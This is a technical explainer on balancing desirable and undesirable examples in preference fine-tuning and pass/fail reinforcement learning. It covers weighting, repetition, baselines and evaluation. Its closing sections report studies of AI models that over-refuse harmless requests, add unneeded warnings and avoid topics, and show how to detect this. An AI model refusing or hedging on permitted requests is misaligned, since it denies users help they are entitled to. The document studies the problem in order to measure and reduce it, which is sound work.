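With weights of 10 and 1, the effective sample size is 20,000² / 110,000, or about 3,600. *FOSSIL* (2025), which applies the formula to training on small datasets, divides the variance of a single loss term by this number to get the variance of the weighted average loss. The 11,000 examples therefore estimate the balanced loss about as precisely as 1,800 of each class would. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights, warns that the formula assumes weights unrelated to the outcome. Class weights depend on the label, so the figure is exact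 only if losses vary equally within the two classes.

The smaller class largely determines the result:

| Change to the data | Desirable | Undesirable | Effective size after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,636 |
| Drop half of the undesirable examples | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,333 |
| Drop nine-tenths of them | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Collect 1,000 more undesirable examples | 1,000 | 11,000 | 3,667 |
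| Collect 1,000 more desirable examples | 2,000 | 10,000 | 6,667 |

A thousand new desirable labels nearly double the effective size, while a thousand new undesirable ones add less than 1%. Repeating examples doesn't increase it, since a copy contains no new information.

Discarding examples at random can remove every example of an uncommon failure. If 20 of the 10,000 undesirable examples show the assistant inventing a refund policy, a random tenth of the data contains two of them on average, but has a 12% chance of containing none. If none remain, the model might never learn to avoid that failure.

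### Gradient noise

Training computes each update from a small batch of examples, so the updates vary from batch to batch. Weighting increases this variation. With a weight of 10, one example in eleven pushes ten times as hard as the others, whereas with repetition half the examples are desirable and all push equally hard. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, derive the variance for each method. If the two classes have gradients of similar size and the average gradient is small, weighting gives about three times the variance of repetition:

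½² / (1/11) + ½² / (10/11) = 3.0

In one toy problem, training should settle in the slightly deeper of two valleys in the loss. If the data underrepresents the group that favors that valley by 10 to 1, reweighting keeps training there only at learning rates up to about 0.36, while resampling works up to about 2.

The difference also appears in language models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, trained a translation model on 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian. The gradient's size had a variance between batches of 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with repetition. The model also learned faster with repetition, although both methods reached the same validation loss with enough training.

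Weights of 10 and 1 also raise the average weight from 1 to 1.8. With simple optimizers, this acts like a higher learning rate. *PVminerLLM2* (2026), which gives rare categories more weight in a preference loss, avoids the problem by dividing the loss by the sum of the weights.

At the natural 1:10 mix, a random batch of 32 has about three desirable examples, and one batch in twenty has none. The developer can instead fix the mix at 16 of each. One pass through the undesirable examples then uses each desirable example ten times. If training stops after one pass through the desirable examples, 9,000 of the 10,000 undesirable ones go unused. A fixed mix of 3 desirable and 29 undesirable examples, with weights to match, prevents empty batches, but the average over three desirable examples is still noisy.

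### Memorization and the reference point

A model trained on ten copies of an answer can learn its exact wording rather than what made it good. When Li and colleagues trained a translation model on Romanian and French, heavily repeating the Romanian data made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French. They instead repeated the rare language heavily at first and returned to the natural mix halfway through training. Compared with no repetition, this raised translation scores by 3.1 points for the languages with the least data and lowered them by 0.2 for those with the most.

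Feedback data needs a different schedule, in which the class weight rises as the repetition falls, keeping their product at 10. Returning to a 1:10 mix with equal weights would raise the approval threshold from 9% to 50% halfway through training, and the model would start to unlearn behaviors it had just learned.

KTO limits memorization somewhat because further copies of an answer have little effect once the model has learned it and its reward is far above the reference point. Including an example ten times can therefore have less effect than giving it a weight of 10.

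Repeating or discarding examples also changes which responses set the reference point, while class weights do not. KTO estimates that point from mismatched responses, most of which are undesirable when the ratio of desirable to undesirable examples is 1:10. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that a policy may learn to make undesirable responses less likely after any prompt, which lowers the estimate. Weighting should therefore give a lower reference point than repetition, and a lower reference point is less favorable to the desirable class.

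The effect is larger if the reference point is the average implied reward of the batch, which at 1:10 is close to that of the undesirable class. With the implied rewards of 1 and −1 from the earlier example, the undesirable examples push features shared by both classes down about twice as hard as the desirable ones push them up, even with balanced weights. In a batch with equal numbers of each class, the two pushes are equal.

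### What the fine-tuning experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded desirable examples to test whether KTO depends on paired data. They trained Llama-7B with up to 90% of the desirable examples missing and a weight of 13.33 on the rest, and it still beat a DPO version trained on the full dataset. By Kish's formula, the effective sample was about a seventh of its original size. However, the DPO model was a weak baseline. In the same study, preference training of any kind gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over ordinary fine-tuning, and KTO alone already beat DPO alone on Llama-7B with all the data.

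They also tried keeping only one response per prompt. On OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, this removed 72% of the data. Mistral-7B's win rate against the dataset's own good answers fell from 65.2% to 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so none of these gaps is clear. On UltraFeedback, where the same rule removed half the data, scores fell from 53.5 to 50.0 on grade-school math and from 52.6 to 49.9 on hard reasoning tasks, still well above DPO's 40.0 and 44.1. These runs measure the effect of having less data, since they weren't designed to make either class rarer.

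Removing all undesirable examples leaves the model with no direct signal about what to avoid, and it made KTO behave much like ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. With a small β, KTO averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, compared with 29.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* tests the effect of removing examples from each class separately. Its model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, generates text by filling in masked words over several rounds rather than from left to right. After training with a form of KTO on about 13,500 labeled responses, the model beat its starting version in 65.9% of comparisons. Removing desirable examples hurt performance much more than removing undesirable ones, even with the weighted ratio of the two classes held at 1:1.

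Effective sample size can't explain that asymmetry, because the formula treats the two classes alike. The paper's explanation is that desirable examples contribute more to alignment. The reference point may also play a part, because this version of KTO uses the batch average. When desirable examples are rare, the downward push on undesirable answers outweighs the upward push on desirable ones, and good answers may not replace the suppressed ones. The experiment used only weighting, so it doesn't show whether repeating the desirable examples would have prevented some of the loss.

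Rebalancing can also have no effect. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) trained models to sort interview transcripts into four classes according to signs of anxiety and depression. It scored them by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally. Rebalancing raised the best score from 0.25 to 0.35 for DPO and from 0.32 to 0.38 for ORPO, which trains on pairs without a reference model. KTO scored 0.12 either way. Its average recall was 0.25, the same as that of a model that always gives one answer, and its separate results on anxiety and depression imply that this answer was "neither".

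Arcan attributes the collapse to the method, but an unsuitable learning rate could also cause it. The paper doesn't describe the rebalancing in detail, and apparently set out to balance the four screening results rather than desirable and undesirable labels. It is therefore weak evidence against rebalancing in KTO, but it shows why a developer should check for collapse before adjusting the ratio.

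### Why weights can fade

In a large network, class weights may stop mattering if training continues long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often the network answered "dog".

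The reason lies in the shape of the logistic loss. For an example that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin *m*, the loss is approximately e^−m. A weight *w* changes it to

w × e^−m = e^−(m − log w)

A weight of 10 is therefore equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.3, which has a large effect when margins are near zero but very little when they reach 50. A network that can fit every training example keeps increasing its margins, and the examples closest to the boundary between the classes eventually determine the boundary's position. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later formalized this.

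The effect of repeating examples should fade in the same way as the effect of weighting them, because repetition leaves every example where it was. Discarding examples had a lasting effect in Byrd and Lipton's tests, and weighting didn't undo it. Flipping 5% of the labels didn't stop the fading, since the network memorized the wrong labels too. L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

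Most preference fine-tuning stops long before the weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, compared with the usual three or four. KTO and BCO runs often make just one pass, so their weights should keep most of their effect. Repeating the rare class ten times brings it closer to the point where weights lose their effect. If nearly all desirable training examples are far above the reference point and nearly all undesirable ones are far below it, changing the weights further will probably do little.

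Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study a case between these extremes, in which a developer freezes a network and retrains only its last layer. The data is then often impossible to fit perfectly, so weights keep working, but the class ratio is too small a weight. For equal error rates in both classes, they derive

weight = R + (R − 1) × d / (2n − d)

where *R* is the ratio of common to rare examples, *n* is the number of rare examples and *d* is the number of features the last layer uses. With 1,000 rare examples and a ratio of 10, the right weight is 11 for 200 features and 21 for 1,100. With 2,000 or more, no weight can equalize the errors.

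Their error formula depends on the number of features divided by Kish's effective sample size, so discarding data raises the error rate. With 1,100 features and classes as distinct as in one of their simulations, the error rate is about 5% with the best weight and 10% after dropping 9,000 examples from the more common class.

These results assume bell-shaped data and a squared loss. Fine-tuning a language model can also adjust far more parameters than there are examples, so *d* has no obvious value. The formula suggests that a small class may need more weight than the ratio implies, but in KTO the extra weight would also lower the approval threshold that the developer set from costs. The findings on gradient noise apply more directly to fine-tuning because they concern training in small batches. Li and colleagues also confirmed them with Adam, the type of optimizer most fine-tuning runs use.

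### Choosing a method

If the budget allows, collecting more of the rare class is the best option, because it adds information without adding noise or repetition. Otherwise, weighting alone should work for ratios up to about 3:1, where it raises gradient variance by only a third. For larger ratios, combining weighting with repetition is probably better. At 10:1, showing each desirable example three times with a weight of 3.3 corrects the imbalance with 1.4 times the variance of an even batch, compared with 3.0 times for weighting alone. The developer should also keep the class proportions the same in every batch so that each one includes desirable examples.

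Dropping part of the common class makes sense when computing time is limited or the dropped labels are doubtful. Dropping half of the 10,000 undesirable examples reduces the effective sample size by only 8%, and drawing a different half on each pass recovers some of that loss. The developer should keep every example of a rare, serious failure. This raises those failures' share of the remaining undesirable examples, so their weight must be lowered in proportion if they shouldn't count for more than before.

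None of these experiments compared repetition with weighting in KTO or BCO, so the suggestion of three repeats is a judgment based on other kinds of training. Neither repeating nor weighting can supply good answers that the data doesn't contain, as with the missing Haskell programs.

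## How many failures to train on when rewards are pass or fail

A developer whose tasks have checkable answers can generate as many labeled examples as computing time allows. In the usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each task several times and a checker, such as a set of unit tests, passes or fails each attempt. Training then makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. The class ratio depends on how hard the tasks are for the model, and it changes as the model improves. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software bugs, and its pass rate on the training tasks rose from 44% to 74%. The ratio of passes to failures rose from about 4:5 to almost 3:1, though the tasks stayed the same.

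### A baseline reweights the classes

Say a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Most methods subtract a *baseline* *b* from the reward, so each pass pushes an answer's probability up with weight 1 − b and each failure pushes it down with weight *b*. If a fraction *s* of some kind of answer passes, the average push on it is

s × (1 − b) − (1 − s) × b = s − b

The baseline is therefore the approval threshold. For example, Cursor's rewards of 0.75 and −0.25 are rewards of 1 and 0 minus a baseline of 0.25.

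A common baseline is the average reward of all attempts at the same task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts this average from each attempt's reward. On a task that the model passes 10% of the time, each pass gets a weight of 0.9 and each failure 0.1, so the two classes have equal total weight. KTO's recommended ratio is meant to produce a similar balance, but GRPO balances each task separately. If all attempts at a task pass or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With 16 attempts at a task that the model passes 5% of the time, this happens 44% of the time.

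With fresh samples from the current policy, the baseline affects the noise in the updates but not their average, because an equal push on every answer cancels out. The push no longer cancels when the samples are stored, so the baseline also changes the average. For example, a problem might have two solution methods that pass 60% and 20% of the time and were equally common when the developer collected the data. After some training, the policy uses the better method 80% of the time, but the stored data still contains equal numbers of each. The table shows the average push on the better method's score, which the model uses to compute that method's probability.

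| Baseline | Fresh samples, at the start | Stored samples, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.4 (the average reward) | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.22 |

With a baseline of 0, the model only imitates the stored successes. Since 75% of those use the better method, training pulls the policy back from 80% toward 75%. With a baseline of 0.8, the stored failures keep pushing the policy further from the old mix.

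### The effective share of successes

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, measured how much this matters. Their method, TOPR, adapts REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, to stored samples. They use rewards of +1 and −1 with a baseline *c*, so each correct answer has a weight of 1 − c and each incorrect one 1 + c. If *p* is the actual share of correct answers in the data, their share of the total weight is

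effective share = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

The baseline that a developer needs therefore depends on the data:

| Actual share of correct answers | Baseline for an effective 10% | For 20% | For 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.38 | −0.8 |

In the first row, a baseline of 0.8 makes each failure count nine times as much as each success.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on two sets of 50,000 answers to GSM8K's grade-school math problems, one with 50% correct answers and one with 10%. By changing the baseline, they varied the effective share of correct answers from 1% to 100%. For both sets, test accuracy peaked at an effective share of around 10% to 20% and fell markedly above 50%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they tested only data with 10% correct answers, and the same range was best. The model did slightly better when the actual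 mix of answers set the share than when the baseline did.

To apply this, they kept only the first correct answer from 64 attempts at each problem and filled the rest of the training set with randomly chosen failures. Over several rounds of training on GSM8K, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few correct answers to spare.

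Part of the benefit may come from giving hard problems more weight rather than from training on failures as such. If a model gets nine of ten attempts right on an easy problem and one of ten right on a hard one, the two problems have equal total weight when *c* is 0, but the hard one has 82% of the weight when *c* is 0.8. Le Roux and colleagues offer this shift as one possible explanation for their result, but their experiment can't separate the two effects.

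Decugis and colleagues separate them by starting from GRPO-style balance and multiplying the weight of every failure by the same factor, which keeps the ratio of total weight on successes to total weight on failures equal across tasks. They recommend starting with equal total weights and favoring failures only if the model's answers become too uniform. The ratio was 0.3 to 0.5 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for their 32-billion-parameter model, so successes had effective shares of 23% to 33% and 44%. The smaller model needed more weight on failures than the larger one, but less than TOPR's best settings gave them.

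### Where the lost probability goes

Training on a failed answer makes that answer less likely but doesn't indicate what the model should do instead. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a training step against one token lowers its score and raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's current probability. The table shows the effect of one large step of this kind on a choice among four answers.

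| Answer | Before | After penalizing B | After penalizing D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 69% | 58% |
| B | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| D | 5% | 4% | 1% |

All the probability B loses goes to A, which was already the most likely answer. Penalizing D, which was already unlikely, also takes probability away from B and C. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is stronger when the penalized answer was less likely to begin with. If A is correct, the model improves without training on a correct answer, but if A is another common mistake, the model makes that mistake more often.

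This describes a plain gradient step, but the Adam optimizer rescales the step for each parameter. Decugis and colleagues show that when failures outweigh successes, Adam lifts tokens the model almost never produces about as much as it lifts likely ones. A little of this restores variety to a model that has settled on too few solutions, but too much makes the model forget what it learned from earlier fine-tuning.

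### Limiting the push

Plain REINFORCE on stored failures keeps lowering their probability, because a model can always make a failure less likely. When Le Roux and colleagues trained this way without safeguards, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most answers were malformed. TOPR multiplies the update from each failure by the failure's current probability divided by its original probability, capped at 1, and leaves the updates from successes at full strength.

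A failure that has become one-tenth as likely therefore keeps 10% of its initial push in TOPR and all of it in plain REINFORCE. KTO's loss also levels off, but much more slowly. With β = 0.1 and a reference point of zero, the same failure keeps 99% of its initial push, and one that has become a million times less likely keeps 64%. A fall that large isn't unusual for a 200-token answer, because it takes only a 7% drop in each token's probability.

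Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that GRPO builds on, uses a hard limit called clipping. It stops lowering a failure's probability once that probability has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%. In the TOPR experiments, most stored examples soon reached PPO's limits and the model stopped improving.

Clipping doesn't fully solve the problem either. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO was stable on fresh samples but became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when it trained on samples from earlier versions of the model. Failures made up most of the data and contributed most of the loss. One reason is that the model writes longer answers to hard problems, so failures contain more tokens. Loosening the clipping limits to include more unlikely tokens improved performance when the tokens came from successes but hurt it when they came from failures. The BAPO method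 adjusts both limits at every step until successes contribute at least a chosen share of the loss.

This can be reconciled with TOPR's preference for failures, because TOPR already weakens the push on failures that have become unlikely, and pushing hard on unlikely tokens caused the damage in the *BAPO* experiments. AsymRE, a method for stored samples, lacks this tapering and instead favors successes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains that it does this by setting the baseline below the average reward. A low effective share of successes is probably safe only with a loss that weakens the push on failures as they become unlikely.

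### Training on failures alone

Distributional Dispreference Optimization, a 2024 method, trains a model away from responses that people rejected, comparing them with the model's own samples instead of human-approved responses. Zhu and colleagues later tried a similar idea with checked answers to math problems. They trained one copy of a model only on its failures and another only on its successes, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

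For Qwen3-4B on the MATH test set, training only on failures gave a pass@1 of 94.0% and a pass@64 of 98.0%, nearly identical to GRPO's 93.9% and 98.2%. Training only on successes made this model worse than before. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same training improved pass@1 but reduced the variety of answers, so the model did worse than its starting version when given more than eight attempts.

The result doesn't hold for every model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models:

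- Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved with either kind of example, but less than with both.
- A Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind alone.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on failures alone and eventually produced garbled text. On successes alone, it learned to guess answers without working through the problem.

The garbled text is what one would expect if training raises the probability of tokens that the model almost never uses. Tang and colleagues also varied the weights on Qwen2.5-7B-Math and got the best validation results when successes had half the weight of failures.

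The case for ignoring successes is stronger when the checker can prove an answer wrong but not right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs with only the public tests for each problem. Every program that failed was wrong, but so were 21% to 65% of those that passed, depending on the benchmark. Their method trains only on failures and weights each one by the share of attempts at the same task that passed, so a task where every attempt fails has no effect.

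Across five benchmarks of code, logic and math, Qwen3-4B found a correct answer within 16 attempts 52.9% of the time with this method, compared with 48.9% with GRPO and 46.9% before training. But on one set of programming problems, GRPO got 37.2% right on the first attempt, compared with 26.9% for this method. About a fifth of the passing programs there had been wrong before training, and learning from them still helped. Training on both classes is therefore probably better for an assistant that gives each user one answer.

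### Near misses teach more

Failures also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one add-on to a language model on correct answers to multiple-choice questions and another on wrong ones. Their system, Likra, scores each option by its log-probability with the first add-on minus its log-probability with the second. On grade-school science questions, Mistral-7B got 60.0% right before training, 66.3% after training on correct answers only, and 81.2% with both add-ons. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the correct ones typically added less than one.

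Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions and then text from an unrelated test. But even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, so some of the gain can't come from learning specific mistakes. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, accuracy reached 96%. A language model generated that test's wrong endings, so Likra may partly have learned to recognize their style.

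Likra also avoids the problem of where lost probability goes, because its second add-on learns to imitate wrong answers in the ordinary way and the subtraction happens only when the system scores the options. The experiment therefore shows that wrong answers carry useful information, but not that a policy can safely learn from them by making them less likely.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, found a similar effect in models that write their own solutions. They trained a model to produce well-argued but wrong answers to math problems, then used those as the rejected responses in DPO. Of the ways they tried to use failures, including randomly sampled wrong answers, only this one consistently did better than reinforcement learning alone across three models.

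Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment*, measured how forgetting each of 150 random groups of 32 negative examples affected Llama 2's alignment with human preferences. Forgetting some groups improved alignment, while forgetting others made it worse. The effect of training on failures therefore depends on which ones are used as well as how many, and a developer who has too many could keep the plausible ones instead of a random sample.

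### Why KTO's rule differs

The studies with checked answers all favor failures to some degree, while KTO's rule favors balance or slightly more weight on desirable examples:

| Study | Training data | Best or chosen ratio of successes to failures, after weighting | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Roux and colleagues | Stored, checked answers | 1:9 to 1:4 | 10–20% |
| Decugis and colleagues, smaller model | New, checked answers | 3:10 to 1:2 | 23–33% |
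| Tang and colleagues | New, checked answers | About 1:2 | About 33% |
| Decugis and colleagues, larger model | New, checked answers | 4:5 | 44% |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Stored preference data | 1:1 to 3:2 | 50–60% |

Label reliability probably explains a large part of the gap. The choice of benchmark alone can't explain it, because the first and last studies both measured accuracy on GSM8K. A wrong final answer to a math problem is certainly wrong, while a response that lost a comparison may be acceptable. If the help assistant's developer used an effective share of 15% with labels from split comparisons, 57% of the net downward push would fall on acceptable responses. However, none of these studies varied the label error rate and the class ratio together. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they also changed the loss, and in their data the successes were the unreliable labels.

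Whether samples are fresh or stored doesn't explain the difference. Xi and colleagues found that failures become more dangerous as samples age, which would favor training on fewer of them when the data is stored. Yet Le Roux and colleagues used stored data and found the strongest preference for failures.

The choice of loss matters. Le Roux and colleagues compared TOPR with a version that also shrinks the updates from successes as they become unlikely. When successes had a large share of the weight, both did about equally well. When successes had a small share, training lowered the probability of correct answers along with wrong ones, and only TOPR recovered. KTO shrinks the updates from failures far more slowly than TOPR does, which may be a reason to give failures less weight in KTO, but none of these studies tested KTO across the same range.

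The shift toward hard problems may explain some of the rest. Extra weight on negative examples favors harder prompts in TOPR, but not in split preference data, where every prompt has one winner and one loser. Decugis and colleagues chose ratios closer to balance once they had removed this effect, but they also used different models and a different loss, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A developer could separate these explanations by training with KTO on checked answers at several class weights, then repeating the runs with a known share of the correct answers relabeled as failures. Without such a test, the 10% to 20% range is a poor guide for votes or split comparisons. If the checks are reliable and the loss tapers, a developer could reasonably start by giving failures up to twice the total weight of successes.

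## Testing what the model has learned to avoid

A fine-tuned model can win most comparisons with the old version even if it has stopped doing something useful. Suppose the help assistant's new version refuses 5% of requests, all of which the old version answered well. If it loses all of those comparisons and wins 60% of the rest, its overall win rate is 57%, which most developers would call an improvement. To find the refusals, the developer also has to check which behaviors became rarer.

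### Setting up the test

Before training, the developer prepares the test by drawing a random sample of responses from the whole log and having raters judge them. The prompts in the sample, and close copies of them, are kept out of the training data. About 80% of the help assistant's responses in the sample will be acceptable, as in real use. Small topics need extra ratings, which won't distort the overall figures if the developer weights each topic by its real share.

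The developer can use the rated responses to measure how training changes the likelihood of answers known to be good or bad. The developer can also run the old and new models on the same prompts and sort their answers by topic and kind, such as direct answers, clarifying questions and handovers to staff.

The next step is to train at three or more weight settings from the same starting model. The costs of each kind of error gave the help assistant a weight ratio of 4:3, which requires 75% of a kind of answer to be acceptable before training favors it. Halving the ratio to 2:3 raises that requirement to 86%, and doubling it to 8:3 lowers it to 60%. If voting depends only on quality, the developer can predict how often each version will answer directly instead of handing the user to staff:

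| Direct answers about | Acceptable | Weights 2:3 | Weights 4:3 | Weights 8:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 90% | More | More | More |
| Delivery dates | 78% | Fewer | More | More |
| Password resets | 65% | Fewer | Fewer | More |

If direct answers about delivery dates become rarer at all three settings, the weights probably aren't the main cause. The developer can then check for a prompt mismatch or for negative votes given for reasons other than poor quality. If the three models behave alike, the learning rate may be too low, or the models may have fitted the data so closely that the weights no longer matter.

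To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clarifying questions from 10% of answers to 7%, the developer needs about 1,350 answers from each model. If the developer compares twenty kinds of answer, at least one will probably seem to change by chance, so any surprising change is worth confirming on new prompts and with a second training run.

### Why a balanced test set hides the fault

Testing on equal numbers of good and bad responses can favor the wrong model. Suppose the developer counts a response as accepted when its implied reward is above the reference point, and compares a cautious model with a lenient one. In the comparison below, accepting a bad response counts as three times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

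| | Cautious model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable responses rejected | 35% | 5% |
| Unacceptable responses accepted | 5% | 35% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy at the true share of 80% | 71% | 89% |
| Cost per 100 responses, balanced test | 25 | 55 |
| Cost per 100 responses, true share | 31 | 25 |

Accuracy on the balanced test doesn't distinguish the two models, and weighting errors by the harm they do makes the cautious model look much better. In real use, the lenient model does less harm, because there are four times as many good responses to wrongly reject as bad ones to wrongly accept.

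Some measures don't depend on class proportions. Partly for that reason, Han and colleagues evaluated their model of heart reactions with AUROC, the chance that a random response with a heart scores higher than a random one without. The same property means AUROC can't show when a threshold is in the wrong place.

Another problem with held-out votes is that they share the faults of the training votes. A model that just prefers account answers to technical ones, like the topic classifier earlier, can score well on held-out votes and do no better than chance on a rated random sample.

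### Signs of wrong avoidance

| Sign | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | Share refused, among ordinary prompts and prompts that only look harmful | Keyword searches miss refusals in unfamiliar wording |
| Hedging | Share of answers with warnings that raters find unnecessary | Refusal counts treat a hedged answer as a full one |
| Changes in length | Median length for each topic | Longer answers on one topic can cancel shorter ones on another |
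| Avoided topics | Share of answers on each topic that address the question | A small topic barely affects the overall figure |
| Good answers becoming less likely | Change in log-probability per token for held-out acceptable responses | New wording lowers the probability of the old text |

Refusals are the easiest of these to count, but the count depends on the method. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used a language model as the judge because text matching undercounts refusals by fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. It used 350 harmless prompts and 420 harmful ones, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

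A model can become more likely to refuse before any refusal appears. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, added up the probability that a model gave to a fixed set of refusals. During the early and middle stages of safety training, the total reached about 10% even for normal prompts, such as a request to describe how hurricanes form. A model that always picks the most likely words would still answer, so counting refusals would not show the change.

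Hedging needs its own measure because a judge can count a hedged answer as a normal one, as happened in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). A safety-trained model was asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. It suggested some tactics, then warned that the game might distress players with a connection to the city and declined to explain how to destroy a real one.

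Likelihoods take little computation but are hard to interpret, because tiny changes per token add up over a long answer. The developer should compare the change per token across kinds of answer. If it falls much further for acceptable clarifying questions than for other acceptable answers, the model is probably learning to avoid asking them.

Likelihoods can also change a lot while the model's behavior stays the same. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, 2026) used DPO to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. By the end of training, the model ranked nearly every preferred response above the rejected one, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. DPO compares the probabilities of two complete texts, and both can remain much less likely than what the model writes on its own. Developers therefore need to test the answers the model generates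 as well as the likelihoods.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is probably the most studied form of learned avoidance. Most experiments on it use supervised fine-tuning, so they show how avoidance spreads from one kind of prompt to another but don't determine the right class weights for KTO or BCO.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) credits Bianchi and colleagues with the earlier finding that more safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests more often. Its own tests found the same, along with diminishing gains in safety. Lu and colleagues repeated Bianchi's approach with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. Although refusals made up only about 5% of the data, the trained models refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one asking how to kill a Python process.

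Lu and colleagues trace this to harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes having similar gradients, which means that training on either changes the model's parameters in similar directions. Training a model to refuse one therefore also raises its probability of refusing the other. The similarity stayed high throughout training, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't teach the model to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

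A class's share of the training data can be more informative than its number of examples. In an early version of their model, Menezes and colleagues raised the number of refusals to 1,539 without adding general examples. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 11%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. They then varied only that share, from 10% to 60%, in six training runs. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% with 10% general data to 5.9% with 50%, then rose to 11.8% with 60%.

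The rise at the end may be chance. Each setting had only one run, tested on 34 prompts, so those three figures represent 11, 2 and 4 refusals. The large fall is more convincing. Menezes and colleagues expanded the test to 184 prompts for their final model, but the 95% interval around the measured rate of 9% still ran from 6% to 14%.

Li and colleagues kept the total at 2,400 examples and changed what the examples contained. Some were harmful requests with safe responses, and others were harmless requests that looked harmful, with helpful answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each mixture:

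| Training examples | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

The first model would rank highest on a test that covered only harmful requests, but it refused more than half of the harmless ones. These refusal rates are averages over several benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. The model trained on half of each refused 35% of prompts in XSTest, a hand-written set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and 11% in FalseReject, a harder set of the same kind. A model trained on WildJailbreak, a much larger dataset, refused 6% in XSTest and 49% in FalseReject. Li and colleagues modeled part of their data on FalseReject, which may explain their model's low refusal rate on that benchmark. Harmless prompts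 from the developer's own log are a useful check because nobody designed the training data around them.

Adding helpful answers to harmless prompts usually reduces over-refusal but makes the model somewhat less safe. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding as many harmless prompts as harmful ones cut an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals of plain harmless requests from 32–36% to 14–17%, but raised the success rate of attacks from 2–3% to 5–8%. The harmless examples work better if they resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that examples matched to the cues that set off refusals gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than a general collection of instructions. The reason is probably the same as for prompt matching in BCO.

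The wording of refusals also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models that learned only the reasons for declining refused fewer harmless requests than models that learned explicit statements of refusal, at every safety set size compared, from 256 to 2,048 examples. So a developer who finds over-refusal shouldn't assume that the ratio is the cause.

Preference training can cause over-refusal too. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a round of DPO for safety lowered the share of harmless requests a model handled correctly from 91.8% to 80.7%. With a standard way of choosing preference pairs, the share fell to 51.8% while the safety score reached 100%.

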